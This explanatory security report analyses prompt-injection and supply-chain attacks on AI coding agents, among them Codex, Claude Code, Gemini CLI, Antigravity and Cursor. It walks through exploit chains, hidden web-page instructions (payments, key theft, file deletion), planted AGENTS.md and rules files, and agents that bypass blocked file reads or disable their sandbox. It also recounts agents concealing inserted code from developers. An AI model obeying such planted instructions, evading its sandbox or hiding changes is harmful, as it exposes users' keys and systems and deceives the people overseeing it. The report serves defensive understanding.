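### The release pipeline behind OpenAI's Codex

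On 11 November 2026, nine months after the Cline release, Pierre Martin and Garance de la Brosse of the security company Depi, who publish as Worty and Madder, described a similar path to a much larger target, OpenAI's coding agent Codex. OpenAI distributes Codex through npm, where developers download it millions of times a month. Its public repository had a workflow in which Codex read new issues and suggested labels for them. *Backdooring the next release of Codex through GitHub Action pipeline exploit chaining* (Worty and Madder, 2026) reports that this workflow, too, passed strangers' text to the agent.

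Their attack began with an injected prompt, which let them run code inside the agent's sandbox. They then broke out of the sandbox, read secrets from the runner and used cache poisoning, as in Khan's account of Cline, to reach the job that publishes the package. They say this gave them control over what OpenAI could publish under the official name.

No Codex user received altered software as a result. Worty and Madder say a real attacker could have poisoned a release, but they sometimes claim to have gained control of the pipeline and sometimes only to have found a potential path to it. OpenAI allowed them to publish, which suggests that it accepts the main finding. Depi sells a platform that searches for such attack paths, and the article credits the platform with the discovery. According to the article, Depi's customers had dismissed the platform's warning as a false alarm because they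 could not believe that Codex would have this flaw.

The sandbox is the main difference from Cline, whose agent ran commands without one. It made the attack on Codex considerably harder, but skilled researchers still got through. A maintainer who sandboxes an agent should plan for the sandbox to fail by checking what else is on the same machine and what that machine shares with others.

### The advisories for Claude Code and Gemini CLI

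Elad Meged of Novee Security, a security-testing company, attacked an agent in OpenAI's repository before Worty and Madder did. In August 2026 Meged presented attacks on Claude Code, Gemini CLI and Codex at the Black Hat conference. Witts (2026) reports in *Researcher Finds Same Trust Flaw Across Claude Code, Gemini CLI, And Codex* that Meged tested each agent in its maker's own repository with the default settings. The attacks therefore did not depend on a customer's misconfiguration. Other organisations that used the same defaults could also have been exposed, according to eSecurity Planet's *Critical Flaws Found in Anthropic, Google, and OpenAI Coding Agents* (2026). All three companies have since patched the flaws.

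Two of the findings have CVE records. Both records date from June, although press coverage of the conference makes the findings look like news from August.

Meged found three ways to attack Claude Code's GitHub Action, each after Anthropic had fixed the previous one. CVE-2026-54316 covers the last. Claude Code could fetch pages from Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, without asking permission and regardless of the tool limits a maintainer had set. Anyone can publish files there, and the site counts each file's downloads. An attacker who manipulated the agent could therefore make it encode a secret in its choice of downloads, then recover the secret from the counts. CamoLeak had exploited the same weakness in GitHub's image proxy. According to MITRE's *Claude Code* (2026), published on 23 June, the flaw affected versions from 0.2.54 until Anthropic fixed it in 2.1.163. Its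 severity score is 6.0, which is medium.

CVE-2026-12537 is a vulnerability in Gemini CLI with the maximum severity score of 10.0. When running unattended, Gemini CLI automatically trusted its working folder and loaded any configuration file in it. An outsider who got a malicious configuration file into that folder could run commands on the runner before the agent's sandbox started. Because the attack did not depend on persuading the model, even perfect resistance to injection would not have prevented it. MITRE's *Unauthenticated Remote Code Execution in Gemini CLI CI/CD Workflows* (2026), published on 24 June, lists the fixed versions as 0.39.1 of Gemini CLI and 0.1.22 of its GitHub Action. Google had already issued an advisory in April, as The Hacker News (2026) reported. Maintainers now have to decide explicitly which folders an unattended agent may trust.

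Witts and SC Media attribute the 10.0 score to a different weakness in Gemini CLI, which let a command read the credentials of the program that started it. The official record covers only the configuration file. Both weaknesses may have been parts of one demonstration, and installing the same update is the first step for either. Neither CVE record listed any known exploitation when it was published.

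Meged's attack on Codex used a workflow that looked for duplicate issues. The workflow ran the agent twice in the same folder, the second time with more privileges. An attacker could use the first run to write instructions into the AGENTS.md file, which the second run would load as trusted guidance. OpenAI responded by splitting the workflow into isolated jobs.

### Keeping secrets away from strangers' text

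As OpenAI's repair suggests, a job that reads strangers' text should have no important secrets and no power to change anything, and it should share no files with a job that has either. Guan compares an agent to a new employee, who gets only the access the role requires. Guan also recommends listing the tools an agent may use rather than those it may not, because a forbidden command usually has substitutes. Anthropic's repair of Claude Code Security Review has this weakness because it blocked a single command.

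An agent that labels issues could run as two jobs. In the first, the model reads the issue with read-only access and no shell, and returns a label name. The second job, which contains no model, checks the name against a fixed list and, if it finds a match, applies the label with a token that can do nothing else. An attacker who takes over the first job can then do little more than mislabel an issue. This arrangement suits tasks with a small set of possible answers. It works less well for an agent that writes code, because acceptable code can't be listed in advance and a person has to review the result.

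The two jobs also need separate caches, or separating them may not protect the release. Cline's issue workflow and nightly release were already separate and had different permissions, but a shared cache connected them. Khan advises that workflows with publishing keys load nothing from a cache, and that test versions have their own package name and keys. Cline has adopted the first recommendation and said that any future automation of this kind will be read-only and have no shell.

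The agent's API key is hard to remove from a workflow because the agent needs it to call its model. That key leaked in the attacks on Claude Code Security Review and Gemini CLI Action. A maintainer can reduce the damage by giving the workflow its own key with a low spending limit, so that a thief gains little and the maintainer can cancel the key without disrupting anything else. After a leak, the maintainer should also test that the old key no longer works, a rule Cline adopted after its management page misled it.

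Short-lived publishing credentials limit the use of stolen keys, but an attacker whose code runs inside the release job can still use a key before it expires. Cline has replaced its permanent npm key with a temporary one for each release, and each version now has a signed record of the workflow and source code it came from. Under this system, the key that someone used on 17 February would have expired long before. In May 2026, attackers targeted TanStack, a set of widely used JavaScript libraries. They took the temporary key from the runner's memory and published malicious packages with valid signatures, as The Next Web's *OpenAI says no user data was touched in the TanStack npm worm* describes. The wider campaign affected more than 170 packages. The signature on such a package correctly identifies the workflow that built it but doesn't show whether someone tampered with the workflow's contents.

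Maintainers can also restrict who starts the agent. eSecurity Planet's *AI Agents Create Critical Supply Chain Risk in GitHub Actions* recommends running such workflows only for trusted collaborators and never automatically on a public issue or pull request. Claude Code Action has a setting that controls who can trigger it, and Cline had set it to allow everyone. The restriction would have blocked the attack route Khan described, but it also removes much of the benefit, since a project sets up an issue agent mainly to handle issues from people its maintainers don't know.

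As a compromise, a maintainer can start the agent by hand for each outside contribution. Approval alone is not enough, because in the attack on Copilot, the maintainer who assigned the issue had seen only part of it. The maintainer should read the raw text before starting the agent, and the agent should still run without access to the project's important keys.

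## Web pages with invisible instructions

A GitHub project can decide whose comments its agent reads, but a developer who sends an agent to the open web has no comparable control because anyone can publish a page. In 2026, security companies found live websites with instructions for AI systems hidden from visitors, including instructions to send money and hand over keys. Such pages are rare, few of them look like serious attacks, and none of the surveys documents a victim. But a test on Google's coding editor showed that an attacker could use the same method to steal credentials.

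### How hidden text survives the conversion

A developer may give the agent a page's address, or the agent may find the page through a search or open it in a browser it controls. TechTalks' *Prompt injection attack tricks Google's Antigravity into stealing your secrets* (2025) notes that developers often use agents to write code for frameworks they don't know, and point the agent to an online guide. Such a developer is unlikely to notice a step that doesn't belong in the guide.

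A web page arrives as HTML, which mixes text with tags, styling and scripts, and the agent's software usually converts it before the model receives it. The simplest converters delete the tags and HTML comments but keep the text between tags, including paragraphs that the page's styling hides. Other tools pass on the HTML itself, including comments. A browser tool may use the accessibility tree, a description of the page that browsers build for screen readers. The tree omits elements that the styling removes from display, but it normally includes one-pixel or transparent text. A screenshot comes closest to what a person sees.

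The table shows whether hidden text typically reaches the model:

| Hiding place | Text with tags removed | Raw HTML | Accessibility tree | Screenshot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML comment | No | Yes | No | No |
| Metadata tags | No | Yes | No | No |
| Paragraph that styling removes from display | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| One-pixel or transparent text | Yes | Yes | Yes | Not legibly |

Products apply their own rules to page content, so a developer can't tell from the page alone what the agent will receive. The hidden part can be large. In a laboratory test of an email summariser, Gibney used common HTML techniques to hide an injection (*An Invisible HTML Payload Silently Hijacked Every Email Summarizer Run*). According to ReversingLabs, the software sent the model 1,009 characters, but the reader saw only 537 of them.

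### The sites that Forcepoint found

Gibney's employer, Forcepoint, sells protection against malicious web pages. In April 2026 its researcher Sewani, in *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, described ten live sites that contained phrases such as "if you are an LLM". Three of them received most of the attention:

- One page contained a command to delete a folder whose name suggests backups. The command was in plain view, in a box of ordinary page content.
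- Another had an HTML comment with instructions to send $5,000 through a PayPal link and confirm the purchase.
- A third had an HTML comment that told AI assistants to send the author a secret API key.

Forcepoint found only the text of these instructions, and Sewani does not report that any agent complied with them or with those on the other seven sites. SC Media's *AI agents weaponized through indirect prompt injection intrusions* nevertheless says that hidden commands on the three sites "allowed" the deletion, the payment and the exposure of the key.

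It is also doubtful that all three authors meant to cause harm. In the comment about the API key, the author told the AI not to reveal "the flag", the usual name for the secret that players look for in a hacking puzzle. Sewani considers the payment page ready for use in a real attack because it specified the exact amount and every step. But the PayPal account was called "shiftypumpkin", and a real thief would probably have chosen a less suspicious name. Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, had listed the same page in March and also reported no payment.

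The remaining sites hid their instructions in other places. One used metadata tags to direct AI agents to a donation link. Another used nearly transparent one-pixel text to make assistants recommend the site. A third had a hidden paragraph in its footer, meant to make summaries credit the site's author by name and repeat the word "cows". On a design site, Sewani found text that the styling kept off the screen and a second setting hid from screen readers, so no human visitor would encounter it. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents* reasonably described several of the examples as innocuous.

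Unit 42 found a page with a clearer criminal purpose. It advertised military glasses with a fake discount and made-up customer comments, and contained 24 attempts to make an AI reviewer approve the advertisement. The page combined several hiding methods, presumably so that at least one would escape detection. Unit 42 knows of no confirmed case in which this worked against an ad checker in actual use. Unit 42's owner, Palo Alto Networks, sells products that block such pages, as does Forcepoint.

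### How common such pages are

Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, made the most thorough count of prompt injections on web pages. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses on 24.8 million hosts (roughly, websites), about half of the October 2025 edition of the public archive Common Crawl. Their software looked for 3,963 phrases associated with prompt injection, and reviewers checked the 27,860 matches, many in groups rather than one by one. More than half were false alarms, such as tutorials that quoted an attack. The rest were 12,075 injections on 9,676 pages at 285 hosts. That is about eight pages in a million and one host in 87,000.

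To study what the authors of these texts wanted, the researchers added 3,312 injections from two search engines for internet-connected machines, for a total of 15,387. An injection could have more than one purpose:

| Purpose | Injections |
|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI, mostly by making it produce nonsense | 8,894 |
| Protecting personal or copyrighted material | 4,093 |
| Revealing whether a visitor is a bot | 3,096 |
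| Overriding the AI's task for no clear purpose | 2,632 |
| Promoting a product, page or person | 1,521 |
| Extracting secrets or a system prompt | 13 |

The share of injections that are malicious depends on whether disruption counts as malicious. Khodayari and colleagues class it as offensive, which would make most of the collection malicious. But a site owner who tells a scraper to return random numbers may just want it to stop. Of the 8,894 disruptive injections, 157 contained commands for actions such as deleting files or database tables. These and the 13 attempts to extract information make up about 1% of the collection, and some of them are surely jokes.

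About half of the injections were in HTTP headers, the technical information that a server sends along with a page, so they would never reach a coding agent whose tool gives the model only the page's text. Site operators had added 81% of the injections from Common Crawl, while only 1.8% came from comments and other posts by visitors. An attacker would need to post on a documentation site or break into it to reach developers who already trust it, and there were few signs of either in the crawl.

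Repetition also makes the numbers look more alarming than they are. Sewani saw similar wording on several sites and inferred that attackers share tools. Khodayari and colleagues found that 54 templates accounted for 95% of the injections, but they found no evidence that anyone coordinated them. One template, which directs users to another site and then tells the AI to stop, appeared on 359 pages of a single host.

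Google searched several editions of the same archive, each with 2 to 3 billion pages. It searched for known phrases, used Gemini to identify matches that seemed suspiciously out of place, and then had people check the results. The malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026, but Google doesn't publish the counts, so the increase may be from a very small number. Google found pranks, search manipulation and a trap page that sends AI readers an endless stream of text. It also found commands to delete a visitor's files, but considered them unlikely to work. Few page authors had adopted the more advanced data-theft techniques that researchers published in 2025.

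These counts are minimums. Khodayari and colleagues searched for known English phrases, which would miss instructions with new wording or in other languages. Common Crawl also excludes pages behind a login, and a careful attacker could show the instructions only to AI agents and send Common Crawl a harmless page.

For *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?*, Nakibly and Babo (2026), who work for the security vendor Radware, searched GitHub for hidden text without relying on specific phrases. Their software extracted text that GitHub doesn't display, two language models assessed it, and the researchers reviewed what remained by hand. In 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, they found 2,281 hidden texts addressed to AI, or 16 per million. Two thirds were notes that projects use to coordinate their own agents. Only 43 were attacks, about one in every 3.3 million items. The researchers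 also checked the README files, which agents often read as documentation, of two million popular repositories and reported four attacks.

The attacks on GitHub were rare but more targeted than most attacks on the web. More than half targeted a maintainer's own agent, and one in five named that agent's actual tools or output fields, so the attacker must have studied the project first. In July 2026, someone filed what looked like an ordinary bug report in the repository of Google's Gemini CLI. It contained a hidden comment with instructions for the agent that looks for duplicate issues to copy the workflow's GitHub token to a place where a later step could leak it.

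### The Antigravity demonstration

In November 2025, Google launched Antigravity, a code editor with an agent that runs on Gemini. PromptArmor, which sells monitoring of third-party AI products, documents an attack on Antigravity from start to finish in *Google Antigravity Exfiltrates Data*. Willison (2025) linked to the report under the same title on 25 November, within days of the launch.

In the demonstration, a developer wanted to connect an application to a new feature of Oracle's business software and gave Gemini the address of a guide found online. Halfway down the page, in one-point type, were instructions for using a tool that would help visualise the developer's code. The tool did not exist. The instructions presented the theft as one more step in the setup, and Gemini accepted it as part of the task. The attack then proceeded as follows:

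1. Gemini read the project's code and tried to open the .env file, where developers commonly keep access keys. A default setting blocked it.
2. Gemini printed the file with a terminal command instead, since the block covered only its file-reading tool.
3. It put the keys and some of the code into a web address.
4. It started a second agent, which controls a browser, and told it to open that address.
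5. Antigravity checked the address against its list of approved sites. The default list included a public service that lets anyone record incoming requests, so the browser opened the address and the attacker could read the keys in the service's log.

PromptArmor used the settings that Antigravity recommends during installation, which let Gemini decide when a person should review a plan or a command. A developer who was watching could still have stopped the attack. But Antigravity lets users run several agents at once and check on them occasionally, which means they don't see much of the work. The attack required the browser feature, which the user has to set up, but PromptArmor says it found three other ways to get data out without that feature.

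The demonstration shows that the attack is possible, but PromptArmor doesn't say how many attempts it needed, so the success rate is unknown. The failures it exposed don't depend on that rate. A rule about a secret file has to cover every tool that can read the file. The approved logging service had the same effect as GitHub's image proxy in CamoLeak.

Google already warned new users about the risk of data theft when they first opened Antigravity. PromptArmor took this as a sign that Google knew of the problem and published the attack without first reporting it privately. PromptArmor objected that a warning is not an adequate substitute for a fix in a product designed to work unsupervised.

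Other researchers found similar weaknesses in Antigravity. Antigravity is based on Windsurf, an editor whose code Google had licensed in a deal worth about $2.4 billion. Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* describes vulnerabilities that its author had disclosed to Windsurf in May 2025 and that were still present in Antigravity. The security firm CovertSwarm later tested Antigravity and found that such weaknesses remained, although Google had acknowledged the earlier findings. It is unclear whether PromptArmor's exact steps still work.

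### How often the instructions work

Khodayari and colleagues also tested how models respond to injections that people had published. They gave 13 models pages containing 100 different injections, in four formats, and asked for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of the runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a snapshot of the rendered page and 0.2% with the complete server response. The tags and styling in HTML may help a model recognise that a passage is hidden, whereas in plain text the passage looks like the rest of the page.

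Part of the difference comes from failed runs. About a fifth of the runs with HTML ended in an error, mostly because the page was too long for the model to accept. A developer who chose HTML for safety would therefore sometimes get no answer.

Small models were the most vulnerable, following 8% of plain-text injections. The two commercial models, including GPT-5.4, followed five injections in 800 runs and pointed out the injection in a quarter of the runs. In six cases across all models, the model identified the injection and still obeyed it. Size also mattered on GitHub, where one small, fast model carried out 19% of the 43 attacks that Nakibly and Babo replayed against five models.

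These rates say little about a skilled attacker, who would test different wordings and disguise the instruction as part of the task, as PromptArmor did. Model makers try to measure that risk with stronger attacks. VentureBeat, Digital Applied (2026) and The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection* have reported results from Anthropic's system cards, the documents it publishes with new models:

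| Model (2026) | Test | Successful attacks | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Restricted coding environment | 0% in 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, no added safeguards | 17.8% after 1 attempt, 78.6% after 200 | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, with safeguards | 57.1% after 200 attempts | VentureBeat |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 2.09% | Digital Applied |
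| Fable 5 | Coding, attacks that adapt to the model | 0.41% | Digital Applied |
| Opus 4.8 | General test by the security firm Gray Swan | 5.5% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Fable 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 2.8% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | General test by Gray Swan | 2.0% after 15 attempts | The Decoder |
| Opus 5 | Browser use, 129 scenarios | 0% | The Decoder |

Newer models did better in the same test. Attacks that always failed against Opus 4.6 in a coding environment often succeeded when the model worked through a graphical interface, so a single attack success rate for a model can mislead. Many coding agents now work in both settings, because they write an application and then open it in a browser to check it.

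The zero for Opus 5 is impressive but doesn't prove immunity. Even if the 129 scenarios were a random sample of real attacks, the true success rate could be as high as about 2%. Anthropic also chose the scenarios and ran the model in its own software, so the model may do worse in another company's agent. Anthropic has since released newer models, including Claude Fable 5.1, whose *System Card* (2026) appeared in September.

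A success rate of 1% or 2% is low for a developer who occasionally sends an agent to an unfamiliar page, but the attacker gets another attempt, with no extra work, each time any agent visits, and a single success can yield working cloud keys. A page can also stay online after the model that resisted it has been replaced. Of the pages with injections that Khodayari and colleagues could trace in web archives, 66% had already contained one a year earlier.

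## Instruction files that agents obey: the AGENTS.md found in a Downloads folder

Model makers train their models to distrust instructions in web pages and other tool output, but developers put instruction files such as AGENTS.md in projects because they want agents to follow them. On 22 October 2026, Forever Security published a case in which an AGENTS.md in a customer's Downloads folder directed a coding agent to install malware. Nobody knew how the file had got there.

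### The alert and the file behind it

Forever Security sells software that monitors AI agents on company computers. According to the company's *Markdown Is the New Executable*, by the researchers Gal Weizman and Omer Samet, this software stopped an agent from installing function-color, an npm package already known to be malicious, before any of the package's code ran. The researchers traced the agent's choice of package to a 13 KB AGENTS.md file in the folder where the agent was working.

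The file looked like ordinary engineering guidelines. A section near the end presented installing the package as a way to set up tools before starting the user's task. Markovic (2026) reports in *AI coding agents fall for malicious instructions planted in the Downloads folder* that agents refuse a short request to install the package, and that the researchers attribute the file's success to its length and dull tone.

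The package belonged to a campaign that had gone unnoticed on npm for about two years. David (2026) notes in *AGENTS.md in Downloads* that the campaign delivers malware to Windows systems, yet the planted file started the installation with a macOS tool. It is therefore unclear how much harm the package would have done on the Mac that the file was evidently written for.

How the file got into the folder is also unknown. Forever Security built a web page that saves an AGENTS.md in the visitor's Downloads folder without a click, but the evidence doesn't establish the claim in its article's full title that attackers are planting files from the web. Somebody could also have saved the file from an email or unpacked it from an archive. David reports that journalists at BleepingComputer tried the page and found that Chrome, Edge and Firefox save the file without asking but show a notification, while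 Brave asks first.

A file in Downloads matters only if people start agents there. Weizman told BleepingComputer that people do this to tidy the folder or work on something they have just downloaded. Forever Security says that about half of its customers run a coding agent in Downloads and that about a quarter of agent sessions open a real browser. VPNLab.io's *An AGENTS.md file in Downloads can hijack Codex and Claude Code* (2026) adds that the customers' machines had launched more than 1,300 Claude Code sessions from that folder.

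These figures come from a company whose product addresses the risk, and "half of customers" is hard to interpret. If a customer is a company, one employee may be enough for it to be counted, so the share of developers could be much smaller. According to the same article's summary for managers, half of companies have employees who use such assistants at all. Both statements can be true only if nearly every company with coding agents also had someone running one in Downloads.

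### What the tests measured

For the test on Codex, the researchers used the attacker's own file, unchanged, in an isolated virtual machine. The attack went like this:

1. The user visits the researchers' page, and the browser saves the file in Downloads.
2. The user opens Codex in that folder and gives it any task.
3. Codex reads the file and adds an MCP server to its own settings. The command that is supposed to start this server installs the package instead.
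4. Codex starts a second Codex session with approval requests and the sandbox switched off, and the installation goes ahead.

Accounts of the last step differ. David attributes the second session to an instruction in the file. Cornelißen (2026), in *AGENTS.md im Downloads-Ordner kapert Agenten*, explains that the sandbox had blocked network access and quotes the researchers as saying that the model wrote the option that disables the sandbox. Both accounts may be right if the file asked for a second session and the model worked out the command.

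Codex ran the attacker's command in more than 90% of attempts. In most attempts, the researchers had replaced the package with a harmless program that opens a calculator, and they ran the real package only once. The figure therefore measures how often Codex obeyed the file and provides very little information about the malware.

For the attack on Claude Code, Weizman and Samet wrote their own CLAUDE.md, since the customer's file was aimed at Codex. In it, they told Claude to change the address where Claude Code sends its requests, and presented the new address as a company's internal gateway. The address belonged to a server they controlled. Each request included the user's login token, and when the researchers tried a captured token on Anthropic's real service, the service accepted them as the user.

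Claude made the change in about half of the attempts, but it often refused. Claude Code also normally asks a person to approve such a change. Once the requests went to the researchers' server, that server could answer in place of Anthropic's model and send back commands for the agent to run. The commands normally couldn't run until the next session, but the researchers got them to run within the same session in about a fifth of the attempts.

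The two headline figures can't be used to rank the products, because one measures running a command and the other measures changing a setting. The researchers found Claude much harder to fool, and the attack that worked on it was very different from the one that worked on Codex. They gave Claude a CLAUDE.md file, but a file planted for Codex can now reach Claude too, because Claude Code began reading AGENTS.md as a fallback in September.

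### How one reading affects later sessions

The attack on Codex needed to succeed only once because it altered settings that apply to the whole computer, whereas an ordinary injection in a web page has to succeed again in each new session. After the attack, Codex starts the attacker's "server" in every session, whichever project the user opens and even if the AGENTS.md no longer exists. The model's judgement plays no part in this, because Codex starts the configured servers itself.

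The change to Claude Code was narrower because it was in the settings of the folder where the session ran and affected only later sessions there. But a stolen login token works anywhere until someone revokes it.

Deleting the planted file therefore doesn't undo the attack. Cornelißen advises users to check Codex's settings for MCP servers they don't recognise and Claude Code's settings for an unfamiliar server address, then remove the entries and replace the tokens. If function-color is already on the machine, Forever Security recommends treating the whole machine as compromised.

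An instruction file can also arrive after a project has passed review. NVIDIA described an attack on OpenAI's Codex in which a software library writes its own AGENTS.md into the project. In the demonstration, Codex added a five-minute delay to the developer's program and did not mention the delay in its summary of the changes, according to daily.dev's *Mitigating Indirect AGENTS.md Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments*. OpenAI concluded that this was not much worse than an ordinary compromised library. That is reasonable as far as access goes, because the library could already run code on the machine. But Codex wrote the delay into the developer's own source code, where it would remain after the developer removed the library.

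### The Rules File Backdoor

The text of the planted AGENTS.md was all visible. Anyone who read the file to the end would have found the installation step, and a filter for invisible characters would have removed nothing. An attack that Pillar Security published in March 2025 used the same kind of file but relied on hiding its instructions.

Rules files are instruction files for Cursor and GitHub Copilot, and developers share them in public collections. *New Vulnerability in GitHub Copilot and Cursor* (Karliner, 2025) describes a rules file that appeared to contain harmless advice about writing web pages. Invisible Unicode characters in the file held further instructions to add a script from the attacker's site to each page and not tell the developer. The hidden text presented the script as a security requirement. Pillar, which sells security for AI systems, called this attack the Rules File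 Backdoor.

The researchers then asked Cursor for a simple web page. Cursor included the script in the page and didn't mention it in its reply. Karliner reports the same result with Copilot. These were demonstrations, with no known victims.

An attacker who targets a shared rules file has good reason to hide the instructions, because the file usually has to get past a reviewer. At the time, GitHub's page for approving pull requests didn't show the hidden characters, so even a careful maintainer could have accepted the file. It would then have affected everyone who used an agent in the repository, and often people who made their own copies of the project. Nobody reviews a Downloads folder, so whoever wrote the AGENTS.md had less to gain from hiding its instructions.

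The AGENTS.md targeted the developer's computer, whereas Pillar's hidden rule targeted the software the developer was writing and, through it, its users. In Pillar's case, a developer who read the finished page carefully could still have found the script.

Cursor told Pillar that the risk was the users' responsibility and did not change its position after seeing a further demonstration. GitHub at first replied that users must review what Copilot suggests. On 1 May 2025, however, GitHub (2025) began to display a warning on files that contain hidden Unicode text and cited Pillar's report in the announcement. It recommends opening such files in an editor that marks the hidden characters, such as VS Code. The warning would have helped a maintainer asked to approve Pillar's file, but it would not appear on a file with plainly worded instructions, like the AGENTS.md in Downloads.

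### Miasma and the files nobody reads

A developer who copies a stranger's repository also copies its instruction files and tool settings. Miasma, a worm (a self-spreading program) that appeared in June 2026, exploited this. It put one malicious program in each repository and added entries to several configuration files so that the developer's own tools would start it. The program collected access keys for cloud services, npm and GitHub and uploaded them to public GitHub repositories that the attackers created.

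SafeDep's *Configuration Files That Run Code* traces the method through a change to mantine-datatable, an open-source component for displaying tables. The change was titled "chore: update dependencies" and appeared to come from GitHub's automation, but it contained the program and five files that would start it. SafeDep, which sells tools for detecting malicious packages, found two more kinds of file elsewhere in the campaign and counted 121 affected repositories.

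| Tool | Configuration file | What starts the program | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | `.claude/settings.json` | Starting a session | Question about trusting the folder |
| Gemini CLI | `.gemini/settings.json` | Starting a session | Question about trusting the folder, asked again if the command changes |
| Cursor | A file in `.cursor/rules` | The model following a written instruction | The model's refusal |
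| VS Code | `.vscode/tasks.json` | Opening the folder | Restricted mode until the user trusts the folder |
| npm | `package.json` | Running the project's tests | Nothing |
| Composer, for PHP | `composer.json` | Installing dependencies | Nothing |
| Bundler, for Ruby | `Gemfile` | Almost any Bundler command | Nothing |

Only the Cursor entry was a prompt injection, an instruction for the model to run the program as part of setting up the project. It loaded into every conversation in that project. The other six entries contained commands for ordinary software to run, so a model that resisted every injection would have stopped only one of the seven.

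Someone reviewing a repository needs to read these files as carefully as the program code. Many people skip them because they look like personal editor settings. SafeDep recommends searching a new copy of a repository for commands that run automatically, and doing so before opening it in an editor or agent, because opening the folder can trigger them. A scan that checks only a project's dependencies will miss these files, and SafeDep acknowledges that its own scanner doesn't fully cover them.

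Changes with old dates are worth checking as well as recent ones, because the person who makes a change can choose its date. Forkast reports that a compromised contributor account added Miasma's files to a repository called Azure/durabletask in a change dated 2020. Another change in the campaign was dated 2017. A reviewer who looks only at the top of the project's history could miss both.

Deleting an infected repository may not remove the malware, either. According to the security company Tenable, Miasma also searches the developer's home folder for AI tool settings and adds a startup command to them. A later session in a clean project then runs the malware again, much as happened with the altered Codex settings.

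Other attackers use the same kind of file. Google Cloud describes a malicious task file, in a folder named "coding-challenge", that several antivirus products failed to detect for days. Google's analysts linked it to an attacker they were already tracking. The folder's name suggests a test for job applicants, who would want to open it and have little reason to suspect its editor settings.

### A repository with no malicious code

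Reading every file would expose Miasma, but in *Clone This Repo and I Own Your Machine*, Hall and Engelbrecht (2026) set out to show that this wouldn't always be enough. They work for 0DIN, a Mozilla programme that pays researchers for finding flaws in AI systems and also sells a scanner. Their repository had ordinary setup notes and a small Python package, neither of which contained anything they regarded as malicious code.

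A developer asked Claude Code to get the project running. Claude installed the requirements and tried the package, which stopped with an error message giving the command to initialise it. Claude ran the command, which called a setup script. The script fetched a setting from the internet's domain name system (DNS) and executed it as a command. DNS mainly translates site names into numerical addresses, but its records can also hold free text, and the attacker had put the payload in one. The payload gave the attacker an interactive session on the developer's machine, with the developer's access to files and keys. The terminal showed only two lines, one that the platform was starting and one that the environment was ready.

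Claude read an error message and applied the documented fix, as many human developers would. It had no injected command to recognise. A person might have opened the script first, but the developer in this demonstration had delegated the whole task to Claude.

The setup script was in the repository, and anyone who read it would have seen that it ran whatever text a remote server returned, which is reason enough to stop. As Hall and Engelbrecht write, no human reviewer would see the payload itself. A reviewer therefore has to follow each setup command into the scripts it calls and treat anything those scripts download and execute as unreviewed code.

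The attacker could also replace the payload at any time by editing the DNS record. A team might find harmless text in the record during its review and receive different text the next day, even if it had pinned the commit it approved. Hall and Engelbrecht want agents to show users what a setup command will actually run, including anything it fetches. An agent could do this for a short script but might not be able to for a long one, because a program can decide what to fetch while running. Running unfamiliar projects on a separate machine with no valuable keys gives better protection.

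### Whether vendors have anything to patch

Forever Security says its findings give OpenAI and Anthropic nothing to patch, because an agent that follows an AGENTS.md is doing its job. Neither company has commented, according to VPNLab.io. Forever Security is right about agents reading the file, since no filter can tell a malicious installation step from a legitimate one by its form alone. But the attack on Codex also required the user to trust the folder and Codex to leave its sandbox, and vendors control how both of these work.

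Claude Code asks users whether they trust a project's folder the first time they use it there. Codex loads a project's own settings only after the user has trusted the project, according to OpenAI's *Configuration Reference*. Asking for trust helps with a newly copied repository if the user looks inside before answering, but it helps much less in Downloads. Markovic reports that Codex treats the folder as trusted once the user has worked there, so that trust also covers files that arrive later. The same gap helped Miasma when a developer updated an already trusted project.

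If a user starts Claude Code directly in the home folder, the trust decision already lasts only for that session. Anthropic and OpenAI could both apply this rule to Downloads. An agent could also ask the user to confirm trust again whenever an instruction file appears or changes. Gemini CLI does something similar for startup commands. But developers often change their own instruction files, and would soon stop reading the question if it appeared every time.

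Claude Code also skips the question in non-interactive runs, where nobody is there to answer it. The security company Backslash Security showed that Codex, in non-interactive mode, carried out a command in a planted AGENTS.md during an unrelated task without asking.

Even an attentive user gets no warning about some files. The Hacker News (2026) reported in July on an attack whose instruction was in a README. Claude Code ran the attacker's program during a security check of the project without showing a trust prompt, although planted settings files do trigger one.

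**Approval of commands.** In manual mode, Claude Code can read files but asks before it edits them or runs most commands, according to Anthropic. In auto mode, it approves some actions itself, sends others to a classifier that judges whether they are safe, and asks the user about the rest. In August 2026, Willison noted in *Breaking Claude Code Opus 5 Auto Mode* that Anthropic had recently made auto mode the default. He was discussing an attack by the researcher Johann Rehberger, who reported getting past auto mode in 80% of attempts with files from a downloaded archive. In a few cases, auto mode blocked the agent's attempts to stop the harmful code.

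A human reviewer might not do better. People tire of approving routine commands, and they may learn little from the command on the screen. In the 0DIN demonstration, a reviewer would have seen a request to initialise the package, as the documentation recommended. Approval works better when the request is visibly odd, such as a change to the address that receives the user's login token.

A sandbox can protect the user even if nobody notices the attack. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* describes sandboxing as a way to keep the user safe even if the code inside is compromised. OpenAI's *Codex* documentation describes a sandbox that has no network access by default and usually limits the agent to the current workspace. Codex asks the user before going beyond these limits, unless the user has set it to never ask or to run without a sandbox.

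Under those defaults, Codex should have asked for approval at least once during the attack, because its main settings file is outside Downloads and installing the package requires the network. It is unclear whether the testers approved a request, used looser settings or found a way around the sandbox. If an agent could start an unrestricted copy of itself without anyone's approval, that would be a defect for OpenAI to fix, whatever the AGENTS.md contained.

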